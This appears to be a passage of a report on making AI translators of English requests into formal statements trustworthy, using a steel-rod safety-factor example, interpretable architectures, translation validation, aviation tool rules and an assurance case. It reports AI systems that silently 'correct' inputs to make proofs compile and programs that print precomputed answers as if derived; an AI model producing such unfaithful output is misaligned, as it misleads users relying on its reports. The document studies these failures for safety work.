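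The paper also proposes a use for sparse models that needs less compute. A sparse model is trained alongside an existing one, with connections that convert each model's activity into the other's. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed what the ordinary model wrote. This is preliminary, but the sparse model could be limited to one narrow, important kind of behaviour, perhaps how a translator handles numbers and conditions.

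### What later studies found

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on SimpleStories, another collection of simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks about choosing pronouns, but the advantage was weaker on a task about question marks.

Drori then ran the search program on an absurd task, continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". It found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the real pronoun task. No model would have learned the absurd task from stories, so the program must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

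Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". If the two people are always of opposite sexes, a circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the first person's sex or by picking the opposite of the second person's. The full model wasn't picking the opposite, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent when both people were of the same sex. Many of the extracted circuits did pick the opposite, and gave the right pronoun almost no probability in those same-sex sentences. Drori attributes this to the search program, not sparse training, so the approach might still work with better tests of completeness.

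In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing any tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

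| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

One weight in the OpenAI model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". The difference between sparse and ordinary models is large, but even in the best model, most nonzero weights have no reliable rule for when they matter. The rules also don't describe what a weight does.

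*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) is the follow-up most relevant to a translator. Sheng and Fu trained models with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of small logical proofs in Lean. For example, given proofs of *p* and of *q*, the model had to write the step that proves "*p* and *q*". They compared circuits from an ordinary model and one with 75 percent of its weights set to zero. The two models seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but much of the agreement disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally important heads at random. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap was sometimes close to chance. A certifier should therefore be sceptical if a developer claims that an updated translator works in the same way as the old one.

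Builders may not need sparse weights to get readable neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an ordinary language model's activity can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with autoencoder features. But a commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has the same problem as the extracted circuits.

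### Other architectures built for interpretation

Korznikov and colleagues restricted activity instead of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer to be active at each token. This pushes each neuron to specialise. These neurons scored 86.6 percent on the readability test, compared with 60.5 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. One responds to text about loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction of "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to".

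This restriction reduces efficiency much less than sparse weights do. A model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. But Korznikov and colleagues tested their circuits by setting all neurons outside them to zero, and Drori's results give reason for caution about such tests.

An earlier design shows how a restriction can fail. Barez and colleagues describe softmax linear units, in which a strongly active neuron suppresses the others. This gave more neurons a single meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried weak mixtures of features, and a later rescaling step made those mixtures strong again.

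A concept bottleneck model turns its input into scores for concepts that people have named, then bases its output on those scores. For the rod request, one concept might be "asks for a safety factor". An operator could read the score and hold back any inequality that didn't match it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model of this kind with more than 100,000 concepts. It also describes PRISM, which builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. If the translator worked this way, a judge could see which examples led it to multiply by two.

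No list of concepts covers everything that people might ask for, so some designs add a second, unlabelled channel. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant to keep information about the named concepts out of that channel. If the method fails, the safety factor could pass through the unlabelled channel, and the factor's concept score would be misleading.

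Builders can also adapt a model they already have. Barez and colleagues report that fine-tuning can make each attention head read from only a few tokens while keeping performance close to the original model's. That would make it easier to see whether the translator read the word "two" when it wrote the multiplier.

### Training on a narrow, simple corpus

TinyStories showed that very small models can write coherent English if their training text is simple enough. Gao and colleagues borrowed the idea and included 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python in their training data. The builder of a rod translator could likewise generate plain requests for rods, beams and brackets, each with its formal statement. Having chosen the units and conditions, the builder would know which ones the text covers. But if a larger model writes the text, the translator may inherit that model's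 tendencies.

A model trained on a narrow kind of text does badly on other kinds. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured the OpenAI model's loss at 2.34 on Python, 3.70 on simple English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 10, 2.5 and 1 percent for the actual next token.

Widening the corpus can also lower accuracy, which fell on average when Sheng and Fu added training problems with longer names, extra irrelevant facts and different layouts. People who ask for rods will vary their wording far more than that, so a translator trained only on tidy requests needs some way to recognise and refuse untidy ones.

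### Forcing the output to obey a grammar

Software can prevent a translator from writing an invalid formal statement. Before the model picks each token, the software checks which tokens the formal language allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens. For instance, it might allow only a number after "(2 × 2,000) / *A* ≤". Builders can add this software to almost any model without retraining it.

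The grammar guarantees only the form of the statement, and a strict grammar can make errors in its meaning more likely. Suppose the user hasn't named a grade of steel, and the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to a question about the grade, 20 percent to a yield strength of 355 and 10 percent to 250. If the grammar has no place for a question, the software removes that option, and the probability of 355 rises to 67 percent. The user then receives an invented yield strength, even though the model's original probabilities correctly favored a question.

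A better grammar would let the model write "unknown", which would prompt a question to the user. It could also require a separate line for the safety factor, with "none stated" as a permitted value. The model could still fill in that line incorrectly, but it could no longer leave it out.

### Replacing part of the model with rules

Programs translated restricted English into logic long before today's language models. Researchers at the University of Zurich developed Attempto Controlled English, which looks like ordinary English but has a limited grammar and only one reading for each sentence. In "A customer inserts a card with a code", the phrase "with a code" always describes the inserting. A writer who means that the card has a code must write "a card that has a code". A program converts each sentence into a form of first-order logic and can give the writer a paraphrase to check.

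Grammatical Framework, which the computer scientist Aarne Ranta began developing in the 1990s, separates meaning from wording. An author lists the kinds of meaning that matter, then writes rules for expressing each one in each language. One meaning might be *hang(load, factor, steel)*. The English rule would produce "the thinnest rod of this steel that holds this load with this safety factor", and the mathematical rule would produce the corresponding inequality. The rules work in both directions, so the grammar can also turn the inequality back into English.

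Anyone can read such rules, and they never multiply one time and divide the next. But somebody has to write them for every kind of request, and users have to learn what the system accepts. A person who writes "it has to be able to take double that" would probably get an error message. An error message is safer than a wrong inequality, but many users would give up.

A language model can remove most of this inconvenience by rewriting the user's request in controlled English. The user checks the rewritten sentence, and fixed rules convert it into the inequality. Drexler suggested something similar in 2015, with users clarifying their tasks in a subject-specific subset of natural language. The language model can still make mistakes, but they now appear in a sentence that the user can read, which protects users only if they read it.

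### Freezing the weights and resetting between tasks

A builder can also fix the translator's weights and start every task from the same state, as Drexler proposed. This takes almost no work to set up, and it lets developers replay a failed request exactly if they also keep the software and its random choices the same.

The disadvantage is that the translator can't learn from corrections. If a workshop always uses 250-megapascal steel, its staff must specify it in every request. A short settings file could supply the grade instead. A certifier could read that file, but not a preference stored in the weights.

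### Rudin's argument, and why language resists it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable design in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in places, because one that matched the model on every input would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong for one input in ten, people can't tell which decisions to trust.

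Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences was about as accurate on data from Florida. She suggests that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple, so developers should look for it before they settle for an opaque one.

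The usual objection is that her best examples use tables in which every column already means something, and a sentence has no such columns. "Two" is a multiplier in "a safety factor of two" and a quantity in "two rods", and a model has to work out which from the other words. Rules that cover every way of asking for a rod would be extremely long. Gao and colleagues accept that capable language models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture.

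The objection applies only to the translator's first step, turning free English into controlled English, which probably does need an opaque model. The second step, turning controlled English into an inequality, doesn't need one, and using a language model there would add a risk for no benefit.

### Which choices would have caught the dropped safety factor

The design choices would have had very different effects on the request that produced the 8-square-millimetre rod:

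| Choice | Effect on the dropped safety factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller model | None directly, and a weaker model might drop more conditions |
| Most weights at zero | Developers might find the cause sooner, or predict which requests trigger it |
| Named concepts | A program could notice that the concept was active but the inequality had no factor |
| Narrow corpus | Fewer omissions, if the corpus includes many ways of asking for a safety factor |
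| Grammar with a required line | The translator would have to write a factor or "none stated" |
| Controlled English and fixed rules | The user could see the omission before the solver started |
| Fixed weights and resets | Developers could reproduce the error and check their repair |

The required line and the controlled English work best together. The translator would show the user "Find the thinnest rod of 250-megapascal steel that holds 2,000 newtons. Safety factor: none stated." Most people who had just asked for a factor of two would notice the omission, and a program that compares numbers would also flag it. Once the user had corrected the line, the rules would always multiply the load by two, so the user could not get the 4-square-millimetre rod that came from dividing by the safety factor either.

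This arrangement protects only the conditions that the grammar's designers thought of. If the user also writes that the rod must not rust and the grammar has no line for corrosion, the translation omits that condition. The designers could add a line for anything in the request that the translator hasn't used, but they would then rely on the language model to fill it in.

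## Deciding how much understanding is enough

People could use a translator without understanding it if they checked every translation it made. Engineers have long had a similar choice with compilers, which turn the code people write into instructions for a processor. They can prove in advance that a compiler always translates correctly, or check each translation afterwards.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

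CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, is the best-known example of proof in advance. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that a program compiled with it does only what the source code allows, and checked the proof with a proof assistant. Random testing supports their result. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried produced some wrong translations. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof didn't cover. After its developers fixed them, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more.

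In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed proving each of a compiler's outputs correct instead of proving the compiler itself correct. After every run, a second program, the validator, compares the source with the output and tries to prove that the output does only what the source permits. If it finds no proof, the user doesn't rely on that translation. The validator may reject some correct translations, but it works however the compiler produced its output. CompCert itself uses this method for one step, in which an unproved program decides where the processor will keep each value and a proved checker accepts or rejects the decision.

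The method would work well on formal statements about the rod. Suppose a program rewrites (2 × 2,000) / *A* ≤ 250 as *A* ≥ 16. Because *A* is positive, a validator can multiply both sides of the original by *A*, divide by 250, and confirm that the two statements allow the same rods. The validator would reject *A* ≥ 8, whether an engineer or a neural network had written it.

### Why English can't be checked in the same way

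Both methods need an exact definition of what the source means. CompCert's developers had to write one for C before they could prove anything. Nobody can write such a definition for "the thinnest steel rod that will hang a load of 2,000 newtons", because the meaning depends on what the speaker leaves unsaid.

Even mathematicians' English has this problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI system's work on problem 741 from Thomas Bloom's website, which collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Part of the problem is a claim that uses the word "density". The system disproved the claim under one technical meaning of the word and proved it under another. The claim is still open under a third.

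Adamczewski and Bloom divided the checking for their set of 68 open conjectures between a program and a person. The program checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly the required formal statement and doesn't alter the underlying definitions. It can't check whether the statement expresses the original problem, so Bloom read all 18 statements that an automated system had written for the set.

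Reading gives weaker assurance than proof because it depends on the reader's skill and attention. A user who can't read inequalities needs them translated back into words, which adds another step that can go wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a way to automate part of the check: a model's formal version is translated into words and back, and a program tests whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. Rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed.

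The test is useful for deciding which translations to examine first, but passing it is only modest evidence that a translation is correct. Suppose the translator drops the rod's safety factor. An accurate back-translation would be "the thinnest rod that holds 2,000 newtons", and translating that sentence again would give the same faulty inequality, so the translation would pass. Only a comparison with the user's original words would reveal the omission.

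*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) proposes a more detailed comparison, in which a model links each part of the original text to part of the formal statement and then labels each link as faithful or not. For the rod, "thinnest" would link to "minimise *A*", and "a safety factor of two" to the 2 that multiplies the load. A phrase without a link may be a condition missing from the formal statement. The model can also label a link "undecidable", which would suit a request that names no grade of steel. However, the model that makes the links can also make mistakes.

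### A correct proof of an easier problem

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The website had listed the problem as open, and the proof was correct. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users, includes Bloom's same-day assessment that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that the system had solved the easier one. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version in the original paper. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem when he repeated it in two later collections, though he called this speculation.

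The formal statement, which came from a public collection that Google DeepMind maintains, had a separate fault. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that the statement initially contained an unintended extra assumption, which Aristotle's proof happened not to use. Lean could not have detected either mismatch.

The written source can also omit a condition. As written, Erdős problem 728 was trivial because it lacked an upper limit on one quantity. The collection's maintainers added the limit. Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains an AI system's Lean proof of a version that has two constants and rules out the trivial answer.

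Such mismatches are common when AI systems work through many problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a system on 700 Erdős problems and had mathematicians grade the promising answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose. Of the 200 answers they could grade definitively, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the intended problem. The system mostly misunderstood terms with several valid definitions, because nobody had told it which ones the problems' website used. A translator that doesn't know a workshop's habits has the same disadvantage.

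A solver may expose a mistake that makes a problem impossible, but it will still solve a problem that a mistake has made too easy. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem that certain functions reach a highest value on certain sets. If a translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, the statement is false and a prover will fail. But if it changes "some point is at least as high as every point" to "for every point, some point is at least as high", the statement is trivially true, since each point is as high as itself, and the prover succeeds. Dropping a safety factor also makes the rod problem easier, so the solver returns 8 square millimetres without reporting an error.

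Automatic repair can turn an impossible request into a possible but unfaithful one. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for cases where a translator turns an invalid input into a true statement. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it handled 2 percent of correct steps unfaithfully, but 18 percent of incorrect ones. A common cause was a loop that kept revising the Lean code until it compiled. When a student's small mistake kept the code from compiling, the loop fixed the mistake, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

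The same could happen if a user asked for a rod with a safety factor of two and a diameter of no more than 4 millimetres, which is impossible with 250-megapascal steel. A translator that revises its statement until the solver finds an answer might drop the safety factor. An operator can prevent this by allowing automatic repairs only to grammar and sending every "no solution" result to the user.

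Amonkar and colleagues found another fault that a solver can't expose. Some of the programs in their study declared no constraints and just printed an answer the model had already worked out. The equivalent for the rod would be "minimise *A*, subject to *A* = 16". The answer is right, but a reader can't tell from the statement whether the translator used the correct load, factor or steel.

### How many errors get through

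Suppose 1 translation in 100 is wrong and the checks miss 5 percent of errors. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 translations are wrong and 5 of those get through. If the checks instead miss half of the errors that occur in practice, 50 get through. The quality of the checks therefore matters as much as that of the translator, and developers usually know less about it.

An error rate of 1 in 100 would be good by present standards. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tests formal statements of problems that have only one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement is faulty. This test flagged 1.8 percent of the problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. It can't detect a faulty statement that yields a single wrong answer, such as the inequality for the 8-square-millimetre rod, so the full error rate is probably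 higher.

Expert review also misses a lot. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 Lean statements by hand over ten months for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, and reviewed each one in depth. They then had AI models audit the reviewed statements, and the audits found mistakes in 11 of them (22%). In another 7 cases, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption. The paper doesn't report how many errors the reviewers caught, so we can't calculate their miss rate. Research mathematics is much harder to formalize than a request for a rod, but the reviewers were also much more expert than most of the translator's users.

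Not all of these errors would be dangerous. Human reviewers check every contribution to Google DeepMind's collection, but a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, which is the kind of error that produces a thin rod.

A second check helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. If two checks each miss half of the errors, 25 of the 100 wrong translations get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and 50 do when they miss the same ones. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Two people reading the same inequality may likewise overlook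 the same condition. A person and a program that compares numbers are probably a better pair, because their mistakes are less likely to overlap.

Some errors are in the request itself, and understanding the translator better wouldn't help with those. The maintainers of Google DeepMind's collection had corrected 291 faulty statements, of which 252 contained translation errors, 23 came from conventions the source hadn't stated, and 16 came from mistakes in the source. If a user types 2,000 newtons instead of 3,000, even a faithful translation will lead to a rod that is too weak.

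### Why the explanation is harder to check

Users can compare an interface model's translation of their question with what they meant, but they have nothing to compare its explanation of the answer with, because they asked the question to learn the answer.

A program can still check some of what the translator tells them. Suppose the translator claims that a 4-millimetre rod has the safety factor the user asked for. The rod's cross-section is about 12.6 square millimetres, so twice the load would stress it to about 318 megapascals. The steel's limit is 250, so the claim is false. But no formula can settle whether a rod carries its load "comfortably", and an explanation can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for instance by leaving out that the calculation ignored the hook at the end of the rod. A program could catch such omissions only if somebody had listed in advance everything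 the user ought to know.

Even rounding can introduce an error. A round rod needs a diameter of about 4.514 millimetres to have a cross-section of 16 square millimetres. If the translator tells the user "about 4.5 millimetres", a rod of exactly that size has a cross-section of 15.9 square millimetres. It falls slightly short of the required safety factor, which the solver's answer met, though the difference is harmless here.

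The experts who examined LeanSide found 40 steps with unfaithful results. In 4 of them, translating the formal result back into words was at least part of the cause. Errors in this direction were therefore less common than errors in the other direction, but the experts were looking for them. The safest arrangement is for a fixed program to print the solver's figures and round them in the safe direction. The language model can add an explanation, but nobody should need the explanation to choose the rod.

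### How aviation decides which tools need evidence

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, grades software by the worst effect its failure could have. Its companion, DO-330, covers tool qualification, the process of establishing that developers can rely on a software tool. Developers must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output as that standard prescribes. They usually don't qualify their compiler, for example, because they test the compiled program.

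When a tool does need qualification, the level depends on the harm a failure could cause and on what the tool does. Level 1 is the strictest:

| Worst effect of the aircraft software failing | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and developers skip other steps because of it | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Hazardous | 2 | 4 | 5 |
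| Major | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Minor | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The rod translator belongs in the first column of levels because it can write a wrong inequality. By the logic of this rule, it would need no qualification if an engineer properly verified every inequality, no matter how little anyone understood its weights. A program that took over part of the engineer's work by comparing numbers would need qualification, but at a less demanding level.

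The strictest levels require evidence that doesn't exist for a language model. Developers have to trace each requirement through the tool's design to its code, and test the code thoroughly. The short program that runs the model could probably pass, but the weights can't be traced this way because nobody wrote them to meet a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore developed a separate approach for machine learning, set out in its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They must also show that the trained model is stable and performs well on new inputs, and plan how to monitor it in use. The agency asks for explanations suited to the people who need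 them, including developers and users, but not for a complete account of the weights. The guidance covers models whose weights stay fixed after approval. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal rules for trustworthy AI.

This approach suits a camera that looks for runways, because engineers can list the distances, weather and lighting it will operate in. It suits a translator less well, because engineers can't list all the ways people might ask for a rod. It would fit better if users confirmed each translation as a sentence in controlled English, because the range of those sentences is known, but the range of free English requests would still have no clear boundary.

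### A graded standard for translators

The following standard is this report's proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. Like the aviation rules, it requires more evidence as the possible harm increases. In the table, a dangerous error is a translation that could lead to a weaker rod or, in other uses, to a similar harm.

| Consequences of an error | Training-data evidence | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Could a present model meet it? |
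|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: wasted time or material | The fine-tuning examples, and the names of the original model and any model that wrote examples | No dangerous error in 300 random requests | None | Probably, for a narrow class of requests |
| Moderate: injury or a large loss | Searchable text from every stage of training, including that of any larger model that shaped the translator | No dangerous error in 3,000 random requests, extra tests on subjects that are rare in the text, and measured miss rates for all checks | A tested cause for each serious failure found, and detectors for important conditions that simple programs can't check | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |
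| Severe: deaths or irreversible harm | All of the above, plus the order of the data, the code, checkpoints and proof that nobody tampered with them | All of the above, though tests alone can't show a low enough failure rate | An explanation complete enough to prove that no dangerous error occurs in the stated class, or to estimate a very low rate reliably | No |

At the low level, 300 tests without a dangerous error would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 1 in 100. An engineer who spends two minutes on each test could check them all in ten hours. General translators such as MathForm-8B are not accurate enough to pass. A translator that handles only rods and beams, and has to fill in a line for the safety factor, has a much better chance. Mechanistic evidence would add little, since somebody can replace a rod that turns out too thin.

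At the moderate level, the training data are the easiest requirement to meet. A builder could start from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 or one of the small Apertus models and search its training text for rare units and missing conditions. Investigators could probably trace many of the failures they found, since present methods do that best. But no one seems to have published all this evidence for a single translator. A detector for a condition such as "must not rust" would also need tests on wordings that its builders hadn't used.

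Mechanistic evidence is worth asking for because knowing the cause of one failure can help investigators find others. If they learn that long emails make a translator lose track of conditions, they can test many more long emails. Durán and Formanek might object that a good enough record makes this evidence unnecessary, and they may be right for a stable, narrow class of requests. A builder could omit the detectors if simple programs already covered every condition that matters.

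The severe level requires a worst-case claim about a model with perhaps 2 billion parameters, but the Alignment Research Center can't yet explain a network with 432 parameters. People should keep this requirement even though they can't meet it yet, and arrange the work so that safety doesn't depend on the translator. A qualified engineer could write an inequality from the user's request without seeing the translator's version, and a validator could then test whether the two are equivalent. If the engineer and the translator each make a mistake in 1 request out of 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1 request out of 10,000. Requests that mislead them both would raise that figure.

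This arrangement loses most of a translator's convenience but keeps a useful second opinion. It also suits proposals that pair a translator with a solver too capable to trust directly. Those uses belong at the severe level even when the request is for something as ordinary as a rod, because a dangerous solver could do harm through what it designs or what the translator tells people about it.

### An assurance case for the rod

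An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It states each assumption so that other people can challenge it. Suppose a workshop uses the translator for rods that hold shelves and signs in a storeroom, where nobody works underneath. All the loads are steady, the steel is always the 250-megapascal grade, and the translator's weights stay fixed. The translator rewrites each request in controlled English for the user to confirm, and fixed rules then produce the inequality.

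The workshop's main claim is that at most 5 requests in 10,000 will lead to a rod weaker than the user asked for. The argument has six steps:

1. Requests of other kinds don't reach the translator. A program rejects unlisted units and products, and testers have tried to get past it.
2. The translator writes a dangerously wrong sentence for at most 1 request in 100. An engineer found no such errors in 300 requests drawn at random from the workshop's log.
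3. The user and a program that compares numbers catch at least 95 percent of the wrong sentences. In a trial, they caught all 60 errors that testers had planted.
4. The fixed rules turn each confirmed sentence into the right inequality. Engineers have reviewed the rules, and a validator checks each result.
5. The solver's answer satisfies the inequality. A separate program recalculates it, and for the rod finds that 4,000 / 16 is exactly 250.
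6. The user receives the right size. A fixed program prints the solver's figure and rounds the diameter up to the next size on sale.

Multiplying the figures from steps 2 and 3, 1 in 100 and 5 percent, gives the main number, 5 in 10,000. Each figure has 95 percent confidence, so the workshop can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold.

Step 3 is the weakest. The trial shows that people catch the errors testers thought to plant, in a week when they knew they were being watched. The translator's own errors may be less obvious, such as a slight change in a condition's meaning. Users will probably also read less carefully after a few hundred correct sentences. If the checks miss half of the real errors, the figure rises to 50 in 10,000, even if everything else in the argument is true.

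Writing out the case doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice such a weakness. A Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long flying record was safe. The workshop should therefore choose a reviewer for step 3 who would be glad to find a fault.

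Errors the translator really makes would be better evidence for that step. If 1 sentence in 100 is wrong, collecting 60 real errors takes about 6,000 translations, or 200 hours of an engineer's time. The work would be worthwhile even if the translator made far fewer errors, because finding no dangerous ones in 6,000 random requests would put its rate of dangerous errors below 5 in 10,000. The main claim would then no longer depend on whether anyone reads the sentence.
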